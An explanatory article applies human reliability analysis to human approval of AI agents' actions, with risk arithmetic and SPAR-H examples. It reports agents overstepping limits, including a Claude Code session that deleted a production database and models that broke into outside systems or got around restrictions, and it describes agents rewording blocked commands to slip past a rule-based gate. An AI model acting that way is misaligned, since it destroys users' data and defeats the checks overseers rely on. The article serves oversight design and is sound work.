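# How the risk of human error builds up when people approve AI requests one by one

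## What is a human approval gate, and when has it failed?

A human approval gate is a point at which an AI system must stop and wait for a person to allow or refuse an action. Gates matter mostly for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Without a gate, an agent's mistakes take effect directly. But people sometimes approve actions they should refuse, and an agent that works all day may ask for approval hundreds of times. More than sixty years ago, engineers in nuclear weapons and nuclear power began to study how such errors build up, under the name of human reliability analysis.

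Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, may need a programmer's approval to run a project's tests while working on a change the programmer requested. The session pauses and a box appears. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the box contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four possible answers. "Yes" runs the command once. "No" blocks it; if the programmer types a reason, the agent receives it and continues, and otherwise it normally stops. The other two answers also approve the command. One saves a standing permission for every command that begins with `npm test`, which also applies in later sessions on the same project. The other switches to automatic review, in which a model judges the agent's later actions. The program around the model enforces these permissions, so the model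 cannot run a blocked command simply by disregarding the answer.

A request is a proposed action that a person is asked to approve, and the approver is the person who answers. Many actions never become requests because they are allowed or blocked automatically. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands that it runs without asking, and users can write rules that allow or block other commands in advance.

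### Where gates stand now

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Under the `on-request` policy, it asks for approval when a task would take it past those limits. OpenAI also offers a policy under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and another under which it never asks. Outside programming, OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, lets developers require the user's approval for an action or hand the action back to the user for correction.

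Regulators also want gates. IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology authority, asks organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit that oversight regularly. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems more broadly, including the power to override or reverse what a system has done. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the idea of a "human in the loop" to several older fields. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential acts. Someone approving an agent's commands has both roles, usually while doing their own work.

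Companies that make coding agents have begun to remove people from routine approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most of its paid plans have since August started with an automated classifier instead of a human approver. The classifier is a model that judges whether to block a proposed action. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, approval returns to the person. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a few actions still go to a person by default in every mode, including recognised commands to delete critical directories. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use) themselves. Codex has a comparable automated reviewer, but the user is still the default approver.

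Users had already been removing gates themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. So human approval gates are probably becoming rarer, and the requests that still reach them are probably becoming more consequential.

### A yes that deleted a database

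Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reported in March that Claude Code had erased the live systems behind Grigorev's website, including a database with years of course records. Grigorev described the sequence of events in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and an approval gate would have mattered differently at different points in it.

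Grigorev managed his cloud servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure according to a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file", a record of the real resources it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and forgotten that the state file was still on the old one. When he asked the agent to add a second, small project, Terraform found no record of existing resources and planned to create about a hundred, when he expected five or six. He noticed the discrepancy at once, but he was running the agent with permission checks off, and the agent started building before he had finished thinking about the number.

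Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive of the real state file from the old computer. He did not notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder. From then on, Terraform's record listed the production site. The agent then proposed to stop deleting duplicates one at a time and run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on record. That seemed sensible to him, and he agreed. The command deleted the database and the backups he was counting on, because Amazon's cloud service deletes those backups along with the database. Amazon had kept a copy he could not see, and took 24 hours to make it available to him.

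With the checks off, Grigorev never saw an approval prompt and gave his approval in conversation. In the passage Nolan quotes, he wrote that letting the agent carry out changes from end to end had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. Yet when a reader asked on his blog whether it would still have happened with a check before sensitive operations, he answered "Most likely", explaining that he had seen the agent run the command and "was fine with it". Both answers seem right, but for different moments. At the hundred resources he already had doubts and only needed the agent to wait, so an ordinary prompt would very likely have worked. At `terraform destroy` he had no doubts. The command's text is the same whether the state file lists some unwanted duplicates or the infrastructure of a live school, so a prompt showing only the command would not have revealed the problem,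 though a list of the resources about to be deleted might have.

Mitchell and colleagues write that an approver must, at each decision, judge the step as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, and keep in mind the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. They argue that current interfaces do little to help with any of this.

Other incidents are less clear. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 happened after engineers let the company's own coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Amazon called it user error. Neither account shows whether anyone reviewed and approved the specific change that caused the outage.

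### Four outcomes, and what an approval rate hides

A dangerous request is one that a well-informed, careful approver would refuse because of the harm it would do. The definition includes "well-informed" to cover cases like Grigorev's, where the request was dangerous but nothing he knew at the time made it look dangerous. A request is either safe or dangerous, and the approver either allows or refuses it, so there are four possible outcomes.

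| | Approver allows | Approver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe request** | Correct approval | False refusal |
| **Dangerous request** | Miss | Correct refusal |

A miss is the approval of a dangerous request, and the miss rate is the probability that a dangerous request gets approved. If an approver sees 10,000 requests, four of them dangerous, and approves one of the four, the miss rate is 25%, not 0.01%, because safe requests aren't counted. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are dangerous, which is 0.04% in this example. A false refusal, meaning the refusal of a safe request, doesn't cause the kind of damage the gate exists to prevent, but it wastes time, and people have a reason to switch off a gate that wastes too much time.

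Companies can easily count how often people approve requests, but the approval rate is little evidence of how often people approve requests they should have rejected. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still took such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that.

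Suppose two approvers review the same 1,000 requests, 5 of which are dangerous, and each refuses 30. The first refuses all 5 dangerous requests and 25 safe ones. The second refuses 30 safe requests and approves all 5 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a miss rate of 0% and the second has a miss rate of 100%.

A high approval rate proves that an approver missed dangerous requests only when the prevalence of dangerous requests is higher than the share of requests refused. If 10% of requests were dangerous and the approver refused 3% of all requests, the approver would have stopped at most 3 in 10 dangerous requests, even if every refusal was correct. The miss rate would be at least 1 − 0.03/0.10, or 70%. If prevalence is below 3%, a 97% approval rate is compatible with any miss rate. The true prevalence is unknown because nobody has sorted all real requests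 into safe and dangerous, but for ordinary coding work it is probably well below 3%.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex makes a useful comparison. It approves around 99% of the requests it sees, by OpenAI's account, which is a higher rate than the human one, and boredom cannot be the explanation. (It judges a different set of requests, those that cross the sandbox boundary, so the two percentages do not rank the reviewers.)

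Anthropic also supports its reading by noting that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that people read plans. It is weaker evidence that they fail to read commands, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy or irrelevant, while a command like `npm test` gives them little reason to object. Measuring the miss rate requires showing people requests already known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous requests.

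### Three kinds of harm

The harm from wrongly approving an action depends on what the action does. Anthropic graded real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, scores 10. A coarser division into three levels is enough for thinking about approval gates.

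Reversible harm is easy to undo, as with the scratch file. Serious but bounded harm, such as Grigorev's day without a database, takes real money or time to deal with, but the organisation can recover and continue. Catastrophic harm is harm that those affected cannot recover from, even if it happens only once. The kind of harm depends as much on the circumstances as on the action. If Amazon had not kept a hidden copy, approving the same command would have lost the records for good. Grigorev did not know about the copy when he agreed, so he could not have said which kind of harm he was risking.

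For the first two kinds, losses add up and a good year offsets a bad one, so the figure to watch is the expected number of misses, which is the number of requests times the prevalence times the miss rate. A team that handles 20,000 requests a year, with 1 in 1,000 dangerous and a miss rate of 10%, should expect 20 dangerous requests and 2 misses. If a typical miss takes a day to repair, the team can weigh two days of repairs a year against the time a stricter gate would take.

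When a single miss would be catastrophic, nothing can make up for it, and a second miss hardly matters. The relevant measure is therefore the cumulative failure probability, which is the chance of at least one miss over the period. Two gates with the same expected number of misses can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose two companies each average one miss a year. The first has exactly one every year. The second has none in nine years out of ten and ten in the remaining year, perhaps because the approver falls for the same misleading display ten times. If each miss means some lost files, the two companies lose about the same amount over the long run. Heavier losses may do more harm when they are bunched, since ten outages in one year can strain a firm that would survive one a year. If a single miss would ruin the company, the first is certain to be ruined within the year, while the second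 has a 90% chance of getting through it.

### Where human reliability analysis comes from

Human reliability analysis, or HRA, is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at defined tasks and how those failures combine. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces HRA to American work on weapons reliability in the 1950s, and its first formal method to a paper that Alan Swain of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, gave at a symposium in 1962. The following year Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, described the method in five steps: define the system failure of interest, list the operations people perform, predict an error rate for each, work out the combined effect of the errors on the system, and recommend changes, repeating the steps until the result is acceptable. A 1975 study of reactor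 safety brought the method into nuclear power, and after the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island a refined version, published as a handbook in 1983, became central to American reactor regulation. HRA generally explains error by the conditions that make it more or less likely, such as time pressure or a poor display, rather than as a personal failing. It calls these conditions performance shaping factors. Swain's third and fourth steps can be applied to approval gates. The third step estimates how likely a person is to fail at one task on one occasion, which HRA calls the human error probability. For an approver facing a dangerous request, this is the miss rate. The fourth step works out how failures combine, whether across one person's answers over a year of requests or across two people's answers to the same request.

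## How does a small miss rate become a likely failure over many requests?

For a single approval gate, Swain's step of combining the errors takes one line of probability. If the miss rate is p, the approver refuses any one dangerous request with probability 1 − p. A period without a miss requires a refusal every time. With n dangerous requests, and answers that don't influence one another, the probability of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The cumulative failure probability is the remainder:

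1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a company's AI agents ask its staff to approve 1,000,000 requests a year. Of these, 100 are dangerous, and the staff miss 1% of the dangerous ones. That volume is realistic, since Anthropic describes permission prompts as asking developers for dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day. A team of 100 programmers would see a million requests in a year at 40 each per working day, as would a team of 20 at 200 each.

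The company should expect one miss a year on average. The chance of a year with no misses is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. The average is still one because some years have several misses. The chance of exactly one is 37.0%, and the chance of two or more is 26.4%. If the staff missed only 0.1% of dangerous requests, the chance of at least one miss would fall to 9.5% in a year, but it would be 63.2% over ten years.

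A company can read its total number of requests, N, from its logs, but it usually has to guess the prevalence, d. A request picked at random is dangerous with probability d, and the approver then allows it with probability p, so the chance that it turns into a miss is dp. Over N requests the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − dp)^N

and when dp is tiny this is very close to

1 − e^(−Ndp)

where e is about 2.718. The exponent Ndp is just the expected number of misses. In the example it equals 1 and the answer is 63.2%, a little below 63.4% because the number of dangerous requests now averages 100 instead of being exactly 100.

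Under the approximate formula, the risk levels off as expected misses increase. An expected 0.1 misses gives a 9.5% chance of at least one, 1 gives 63%, and 3 gives 95%. Above 3 expected misses, a gate can prevent most of the damage and hardly change the chance that some damage occurs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a stylised example of a lender that handles 1,000 loan applications a month, of which an automated system gets 3% wrong. With minimal oversight, 85% of those errors take effect, at an expected cost of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% do, and the expected cost falls to $225,000. But 30 errors and a 15% miss rate still make 4.5 expected misses a month. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85^30, or 99.2%, so the review would barely protect a lender that a single bad loan could ruin.

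A low failure rate per request can mislead because the risk builds up over many requests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which describes a rule-based gate for agents' commands, warns that even at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. It recommends first deciding how much failure is tolerable in a quarter, then deriving the per-action standard from that.

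### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the miss rate is constant, that misses are independent, and that the number of dangerous requests is known.

The miss rate doesn't have to be constant for the calculation to be useful. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a general version for agents whose chance of failure changes during a run. Applied to approvals, it replaces (1 − p)^n with a product of n terms, one for each dangerous request, in which each miss rate is the chance of missing that request given no earlier misses. If 50 of the company's dangerous requests are easy to spot, with a miss rate of 0.1%, and 50 are hard, with a miss rate of 1.9%, the average is still 1% and the yearly chance is 63.5% instead of 63.4%. This kind of variation can be ignored, but an error in the average can't, and the average may well be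 wrong if it comes from rested people answering a handful of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate which asks more often can be less safe, because a tired reviewer approves by habit. Then p depends on N, and the two can't be estimated separately.

The chance of at least one miss in a year depends heavily on whether the misses are independent, as it did for the two companies that each averaged one miss a year. With 100 dangerous requests a year and an average miss rate of 1%, the chance is 63.4% if the misses are independent. If all 100 requests exploit the same blind spot, so that the staff miss either all of them or none, the chance is only 1%. If exactly one miss happens every year, the chance is 100%.

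Writers on AI agents disagree about which way the error usually runs. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to an agent's own steps: twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only 36% of the time. It calls independence an optimistic assumption, because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Wang and colleagues treat the figure as only a baseline and hold that dependence can push the true one well above or below it. They seem to be right. For a given average error rate, errors that cluster leave more runs with no errors at all, and the errors that follow from a first mistake cannot change the chance that the first mistake happens. For human approvers, who are likely to fall for the same misleading prompt more than once, the formula probably overstates the chance of at least one miss and understates how many misses a bad year will bring.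 (Whether two people checking the same request fail together is a separate matter, and there correlation does harm.)

The chance of at least one miss can never exceed the expected number of misses, n × p, whether or not the misses are independent.

### Working back from a limit

A company that fears catastrophic harm will want to start from the risk it can accept. If the yearly limit is L, the highest miss rate it can allow is

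p = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n)

which for a small limit is roughly L divided by n. For a 1% limit and 100 dangerous requests, that is 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000. A 10% limit would allow about 1 in 950. With 1,000 dangerous requests a year, the 1% limit would require about 1 in 100,000.

The strict target keeps the risk within the 1% limit even if the misses are correlated in some way nobody has thought of, because 100 × 1/10,000 is 1%. But it would be hard to confirm from experience that the staff meet the target, since at 100 dangerous requests a year they would need a century to see 10,000 of them.

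If the company keeps the 1% miss rate, it can meet the same limit by letting no more than one dangerous request a year reach its approvers. So it can either make approvers a hundred times more reliable or stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests before anyone sees them. It can also combine the two, as long as the miss rate multiplied by the number of dangerous requests falls by the same factor.

### Nobody counts dangerous requests

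The logs record N in the formula and an experiment can estimate p, but the prevalence of dangerous requests is harder to measure. Someone has to recognise these requests to count them, and the approver may fail to do so. A count of refusals therefore leaves out every miss. Testing before release cannot fill the gap either, because agents work flexibly across so many uses that, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, no one can list all their possible action sequences and failures.

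The companies that run agents also have trouble finding cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the company's classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but on only 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The second set is small because Claude must attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone must then capture and label it. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set would not include an action that an employee approved and nobody later noticed.

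Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, and disclosed three. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which later yielded a fourth. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in a hundred million, but the rate in this partner's evaluations was much higher. Dangerous requests may also cluster around one faulty setup or careless project.

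OpenAI monitored its own coding agents for five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and none set off an alert at the highest level. That is at most about 1 in 10,000, the same prevalence as in the running example. The match is partly coincidence, because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents, a trajectory usually contains many actions, and a monitor designed to detect misbehaviour may miss an honest mistake like the one that caused Grigorev to lose his database.

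Rates also differ by type of harm. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. If a million completions each became a request, there would be up to 100 attempts to get around a restriction and up to 2 unauthorised transfers. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of approving at least one would be as high as 63.4% for the restrictions and 2% for the transfers. A company whose only catastrophic harm is a data leak should therefore estimate its risk from the prevalence of leaks, which may be far lower than that of dangerous requests in general.

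Given this much uncertainty, the table uses a range of prevalences, from one-tenth to ten times the value in the running example, and keeps the number of requests at one million.

| Prevalence | Dangerous requests a year | Chance of at least one miss, miss rate 1% | Chance of at least one miss, miss rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
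| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

A tenfold error in prevalence distorts the estimate as much as a tenfold error in the miss rate, because the formula uses only their product. Someone who finds the three prevalences equally believable should average the three answers, which gives 58% at a miss rate of 1%. Averaging the prevalences before applying the formula would give 98%, because the highest guess would dominate the average.

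Prevalence also depends on which requests the staff review. If the company automatically approves 900,000 harmless requests, prevalence among the rest rises tenfold, but the staff still review the same 100 dangerous requests, so at the same miss rate the risk is unchanged. Adding agents, however, raises the risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that activity compounds with the number of agents while human capacity to review it does not keep up. If twice as many agents produce 200 dangerous requests a year, the chance of at least one miss rises from 63.4% to 86.6% at the same miss rate, and it would rise further if the extra work made the staff less careful.

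### Refused requests that come back

After a refusal, an agent usually makes another request because it still has a task to finish. When the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, the program tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The next request is often safer. If it is still dangerous, the approver has to refuse it again, so n in the formula must count every attempt.

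With r independent attempts at the same dangerous request, the chance that the approver eventually allows it is 1 − (1 − p)^r, where p is the miss rate. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance is 10% for one attempt and 41% for five. In the running example, the miss rate is 1%. If each of the 100 dangerous requests could be submitted up to five times, the staff would need to refuse all 500 submissions to avoid a miss, and the yearly chance of a miss would rise from 63.4% to 99.3%.

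Five attempts are seldom independent when the same person answers them all. If the approver remembers refusing the first attempt, and always recognises and refuses the request when it returns, the chance that any attempt gets through falls back to 10%, the miss rate on the first. If the approver's memory is less reliable, the miss rate on later attempts might fall only to 2%, which makes the overall chance 17%. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) allows for such effects, with separate tables for the chance of succeeding at a task after a success and after a failure on the previous one.

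Consistent judgement can have the same effect as memory. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which models software work shared between agents and people, treats an agent's repeated attempts as correlated through a "common shock", an event that gives them all the same outcome. An approver's answers could be correlated in the same way. If the approver's first judgement settles all five answers half the time, and each answer is a fresh judgement the other half, the chance of at least one approval is midway between 10% and 41%, or about 25%.

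Remembering earlier refusals can also make a mistaken approval more likely. A person who has refused something four times may assume that the agent has fixed the problem by now, or may want to move on. If the miss rate rose by ten points with each attempt, from 10% to 50%, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts would be 85%. Memory doesn't help if the request goes to a different person each time, or if the approver doesn't recognise it.

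Agents do change the form of their requests. In the live tests in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, an agent was installing software from published instructions when the gate held its first install command for routine review. The agent then tried the same install through a third-party mirror site, and the gate responded more strictly, blocking it as remote code. In another test, after a one-line command to download and run a script failed, the agent split the step into a download followed by an inspection of the file, a form that the gate's rules could not recognise.

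If an approver has refused only a specific command, it is hard to rely on memory of that refusal when the same request returns in new words. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115 about such decisions, and recommends that tools let people distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. Rejecting the approach could also cover later variants, if the program can recognise them. A cap on attempts is cruder but needs no such judgement. At a miss rate of 10%, stopping after three independent attempts instead of five lowers the chance that at least one is approved from 41% to 27%.

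### Is the answer falsely precise?

Giving the yearly chance of at least one miss as 63.4% is too precise, because the company calculated it from a guessed prevalence and a miss rate that it has probably never measured. If both inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected number of misses could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100, and the yearly chance anywhere from 1% to near certainty.

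The complaint is fair as a criticism of forecasts, and human reliability analysts made modest claims from early on. Swain and Guttmann judged their probabilities adequate for comparing the merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within one plant, and for "gross comparisons" between plants. Comparisons are safer because some of the unknowns cancel out. If two gates face the same stream of requests and one has a tenth of the other's miss rate, it will have a tenth of the expected misses, whatever the prevalence. But how much that improves the chance of a year without a miss does depend on prevalence, as the table shows.

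The formula also shows which assumptions affect the result most. Accounting for uneven difficulty changed the company's 63.4% figure by a tenth of a percentage point, while prevalence, shared blind spots and returning requests each changed it by tens of points. A company with a month to spend on the problem would therefore learn more by searching a sample of approved requests for dangerous ones, or by checking whether past mistakes had a common cause, than by refining its estimate of the miss rate from 1% to 0.9%.

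Some conclusions hold even when the inputs are very rough. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. At that rate, a company could keep its yearly risk of a miss to 1% only if its staff received a dangerous request about once every 86 years. Real approvers may do better, but even if they missed only a fifth as many, the company would still have to receive no more than one dangerous request every 17 years to stay within that limit.

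## How does human reliability analysis put a number on one approval?

The formula for cumulative risk needs a miss rate, and a company that has never tested its approvers doesn't have one. Human reliability analysts often face this problem because the failures they study are rare, so they make a structured estimate. They define the failure, divide the task into parts, give each part a base error probability, adjust those probabilities for the conditions and state how uncertain the result is.

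Three American methods follow this outline in different ways. THERP, the Technique for Human-Error Rate Prediction, is the method in Swain's nuclear handbook. SPAR-H, whose main report dates from 2005, is a shorter worksheet method for nuclear risk analysts. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published IDHEAS-ECA in 2022, partly to cover situations beyond the scope of the older methods.

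### Defining the failure and dividing the task

An analysis starts by defining a "human failure event", including both the action and the circumstances. "A programmer approves `terraform destroy` while Terraform's record lists the production site" describes what happened to Grigorev and is specific enough to have a probability, while "an approver makes a mistake" is too vague. The event's starting point also matters, because an analysis that begins with Grigorev's approval leaves out the unpacking of the old state file, which made the command dangerous.

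*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the analyst has already identified the failure event and explains only how to quantify it. In the first two of IDHEAS-ECA's eight steps, the analyst writes a narrative of the scenario, identifies the human failure events, records the context and finds the critical tasks within each event.

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* divides a human action into five functions. For an approver, detection means noticing what the prompt contains, such as the name of a production server. Understanding means working out what the command would do in the current state of the system. Decisionmaking means choosing whether to allow it, refuse it or find out more, and action execution means pressing the right key. Interteam coordination matters only if the approver has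 to involve another group, such as the team that owns a database.

A failure in any of these functions can cause a miss. Suppose an approver facing a dangerous request fails to notice the important detail 0.2% of the time, misunderstands it 0.5% of the time, decides wrongly 0.2% of the time and presses the wrong key 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one of these errors is just under 1%. That slightly overstates the miss rate, since someone who misunderstands a command may still refuse it.

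In THERP, the analyst draws such a sequence as a tree, with a success branch and a failure branch at each step, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The 1980 draft of Swain and Guttmann's handbook also has a separate step for estimating the probability that an error will go undetected or uncorrected. This matters for gates because some approvals can be taken back. A programmer who wrongly approves a long file transfer may have time to interrupt it, but a deletion may finish within a second.

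### Where the base probability comes from

THERP has tables of error probabilities for tasks such as reading a meter, operating a control, changing a valve or recalling spoken instructions. The analyst looks for the entry closest to the task being assessed. To estimate these probabilities, Swain and Guttmann drew on nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, military work, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion.

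An approver is closer to a checker than to an operator, because someone else has proposed the action. The handbook treats checking as a task that can itself fail. It has a table for the probability that a checker will not detect another person's errors, and a further one for people who check valve operations that others have carried out. Those are the closest entries to an approval gate, but they probably describe an easier job. Someone checking a valve can look at the valve and compare it with the position it should be in. An approver has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet, often without any record of what the right action would be. (Analysts who want to apply THERP in a full risk assessment have a companion guide, Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*.)

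SPAR-H replaces the long tables with two base values, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Whaley and colleagues explain that "diagnosis" covers all mental processing, from interpreting a complicated situation to simply deciding to act. The action value is based on error rates for simple steps such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to include both parts unless there is a good reason to drop one, so even a quick approval counts as a diagnosis followed by an action.

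SPAR-H's base value for action errors is small but still too high for a strict limit. The company in the running example needs a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000 to keep its yearly risk to 1%. At the base value, approvers who had correctly decided to refuse would still press the wrong key ten times as often as that. More careful reading cannot prevent these slips, so the gate would also have to make accidental approval difficult, for instance by requiring the approver to type the name of whatever the command will delete.

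IDHEAS-ECA uses 20 factors. Three set the base probability: how familiar the situation is, whether the information is available and reliable, and how complex the task is. The analyst then adjusts it with weights for the other 17, which include the display, training, staffing, fatigue and interruptions. Some, such as cold or resistance to physical movement, hardly matter to a programmer at a desk, but multitasking and interruption are common for people who approve an agent's commands while doing their own work. The analyst calculates the effect of time separately, by comparing the likely range of time available with the likely range of time needed rather than choosing a label such as "barely adequate".

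HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is another widely known method. The analyst picks one of several generic task types, each with a standard probability of error, and adjusts that probability for "error-producing conditions".

### A worked example

Suppose a team is moving an online shop's database at night and has to finish before customers return. Near the end, the agent asks to run a deletion command that would remove the live copy. The prompt shows the command but doesn't list what it would delete. Checking would take five minutes, which is all the time the programmer has left. If the move fails, the shop will lose a day's sales.

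SPAR-H has eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has a nominal setting with a multiplier of 1, and the analyst changes it only if there is enough information to judge the factor and the factor affects performance. In this case, three factors change.

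The time is "barely adequate", which in Whaley and colleagues' terms means that the time available equals the time required. The multiplier is 10. The display is poor, which is another 10. Stress is high, because the programmer perceives a threat of serious financial loss, and that adds a multiplier of 2. Applying all three to the base value for diagnosis gives

0.01 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2

A probability cannot be 2. The problem is that plain multiplication has no upper limit, so SPAR-H has a correction. If b is the base value and M is the product of the multipliers, the corrected error probability is

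bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

With b = 0.01 and M = 200, this is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. In terms of odds, a base value of 1% means the odds that the approver will fail are 1 to 99. The correction multiplies these odds, rather than the probability, by 200, giving 200 to 99, or 200 failures in every 299 cases. Odds never convert to a probability above 1, however bad the conditions. Adding the 0.001 for a wrong key press leaves the answer at 67%.

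In good conditions, the same programmer has enough time, is under ordinary stress and sees a clear list of what the command will delete. SPAR-H gives time and stress a multiplier of 1 each, and the good display a multiplier of 0.5. The chance of a wrong judgement is then 0.5%, and adding the chance of a wrong key press brings the total to 0.6%.

| Conditions | Product of multipliers | Plain multiplication | With the correction |
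|---|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time, poor display, high stress | 200 | 200% | 67% |
| Barely adequate time, poor display | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Poor display only | 10 | 10% | 9.2% |
| All nominal | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Good display, otherwise nominal | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

(The table leaves out the wrong key press.)

Under SPAR-H's worksheets, the analyst applies the correction only when three or more factors are worse than nominal, so the estimated chance of error can fall when conditions get worse. With barely adequate time and a poor display, the analyst multiplies without the correction and gets 100%. Adding high stress brings in the correction, and the estimate falls to 67%. Added stress should not lower the programmer's estimated chance of error, so it makes more sense to apply the correction in every case. The correction makes almost no difference when the probabilities are small.

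Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice. If the programmer is stressed only because time is short, the analyst should adjust either stress or time, whichever matters more, and leave the other at nominal. In the example, the threat to the shop's sales is a separate reason for stress, but another analyst might disagree.

The good-conditions estimate can't easily go much lower. SPAR-H lowers its error estimate when people have extra time, but for diagnosis that time must be more than 30 minutes as well as more than the task normally needs. A programmer who takes two careful minutes over a one-minute decision doesn't qualify. The threshold makes sense for a reactor crew working through a developing fault, but almost no approval prompt could meet it. At 0.6% per dangerous request, the company with 100 dangerous requests a year would still have a 45% chance of at least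 one miss, assuming misses are independent.

The example is more useful for comparing improvements than for estimating the error rate itself. Giving the hurried programmer an adequate display reduces the estimate from 67% to 17%, while removing the stress instead reduces it only to 50%. The comparison assumes only that SPAR-H's multipliers are roughly right relative to one another, which is a weaker assumption than that 67% is correct.

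### How accurate are the estimates?

Much of the uncertainty comes from choosing the labels. Suppose two analysts agree about everything except whether a prompt that shows only the command is "poor" or "nominal". The analyst who chooses "poor" will estimate that the approver misses 9.2% of dangerous requests, while the one who chooses "nominal" will estimate 1%. Someone who sees only the final figure would not know how much it depended on that choice.

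An estimate should therefore include a range and the judgements behind it. Swain and Guttmann provide guidelines for putting uncertainty bounds around their probabilities, and the last step of IDHEAS-ECA includes analysing the uncertainty and testing how much the result changes when the assumptions change. The simplest such test for an approval gate is to repeat the calculation with each doubtful label set one level better and one level worse.

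In 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* noted that HRA was often criticized because practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and because the methods rest on different assumptions, which can lead to different results. The report compared methods in common regulatory use with a list of good practices. Such a comparison can show whether a method leads an analyst to consider the right things, but not whether its probabilities are correct. The report also recommended matching the method to the question. For example, a method that predicts failure only from the time available is unsuitable by itself for finding out why people fail.

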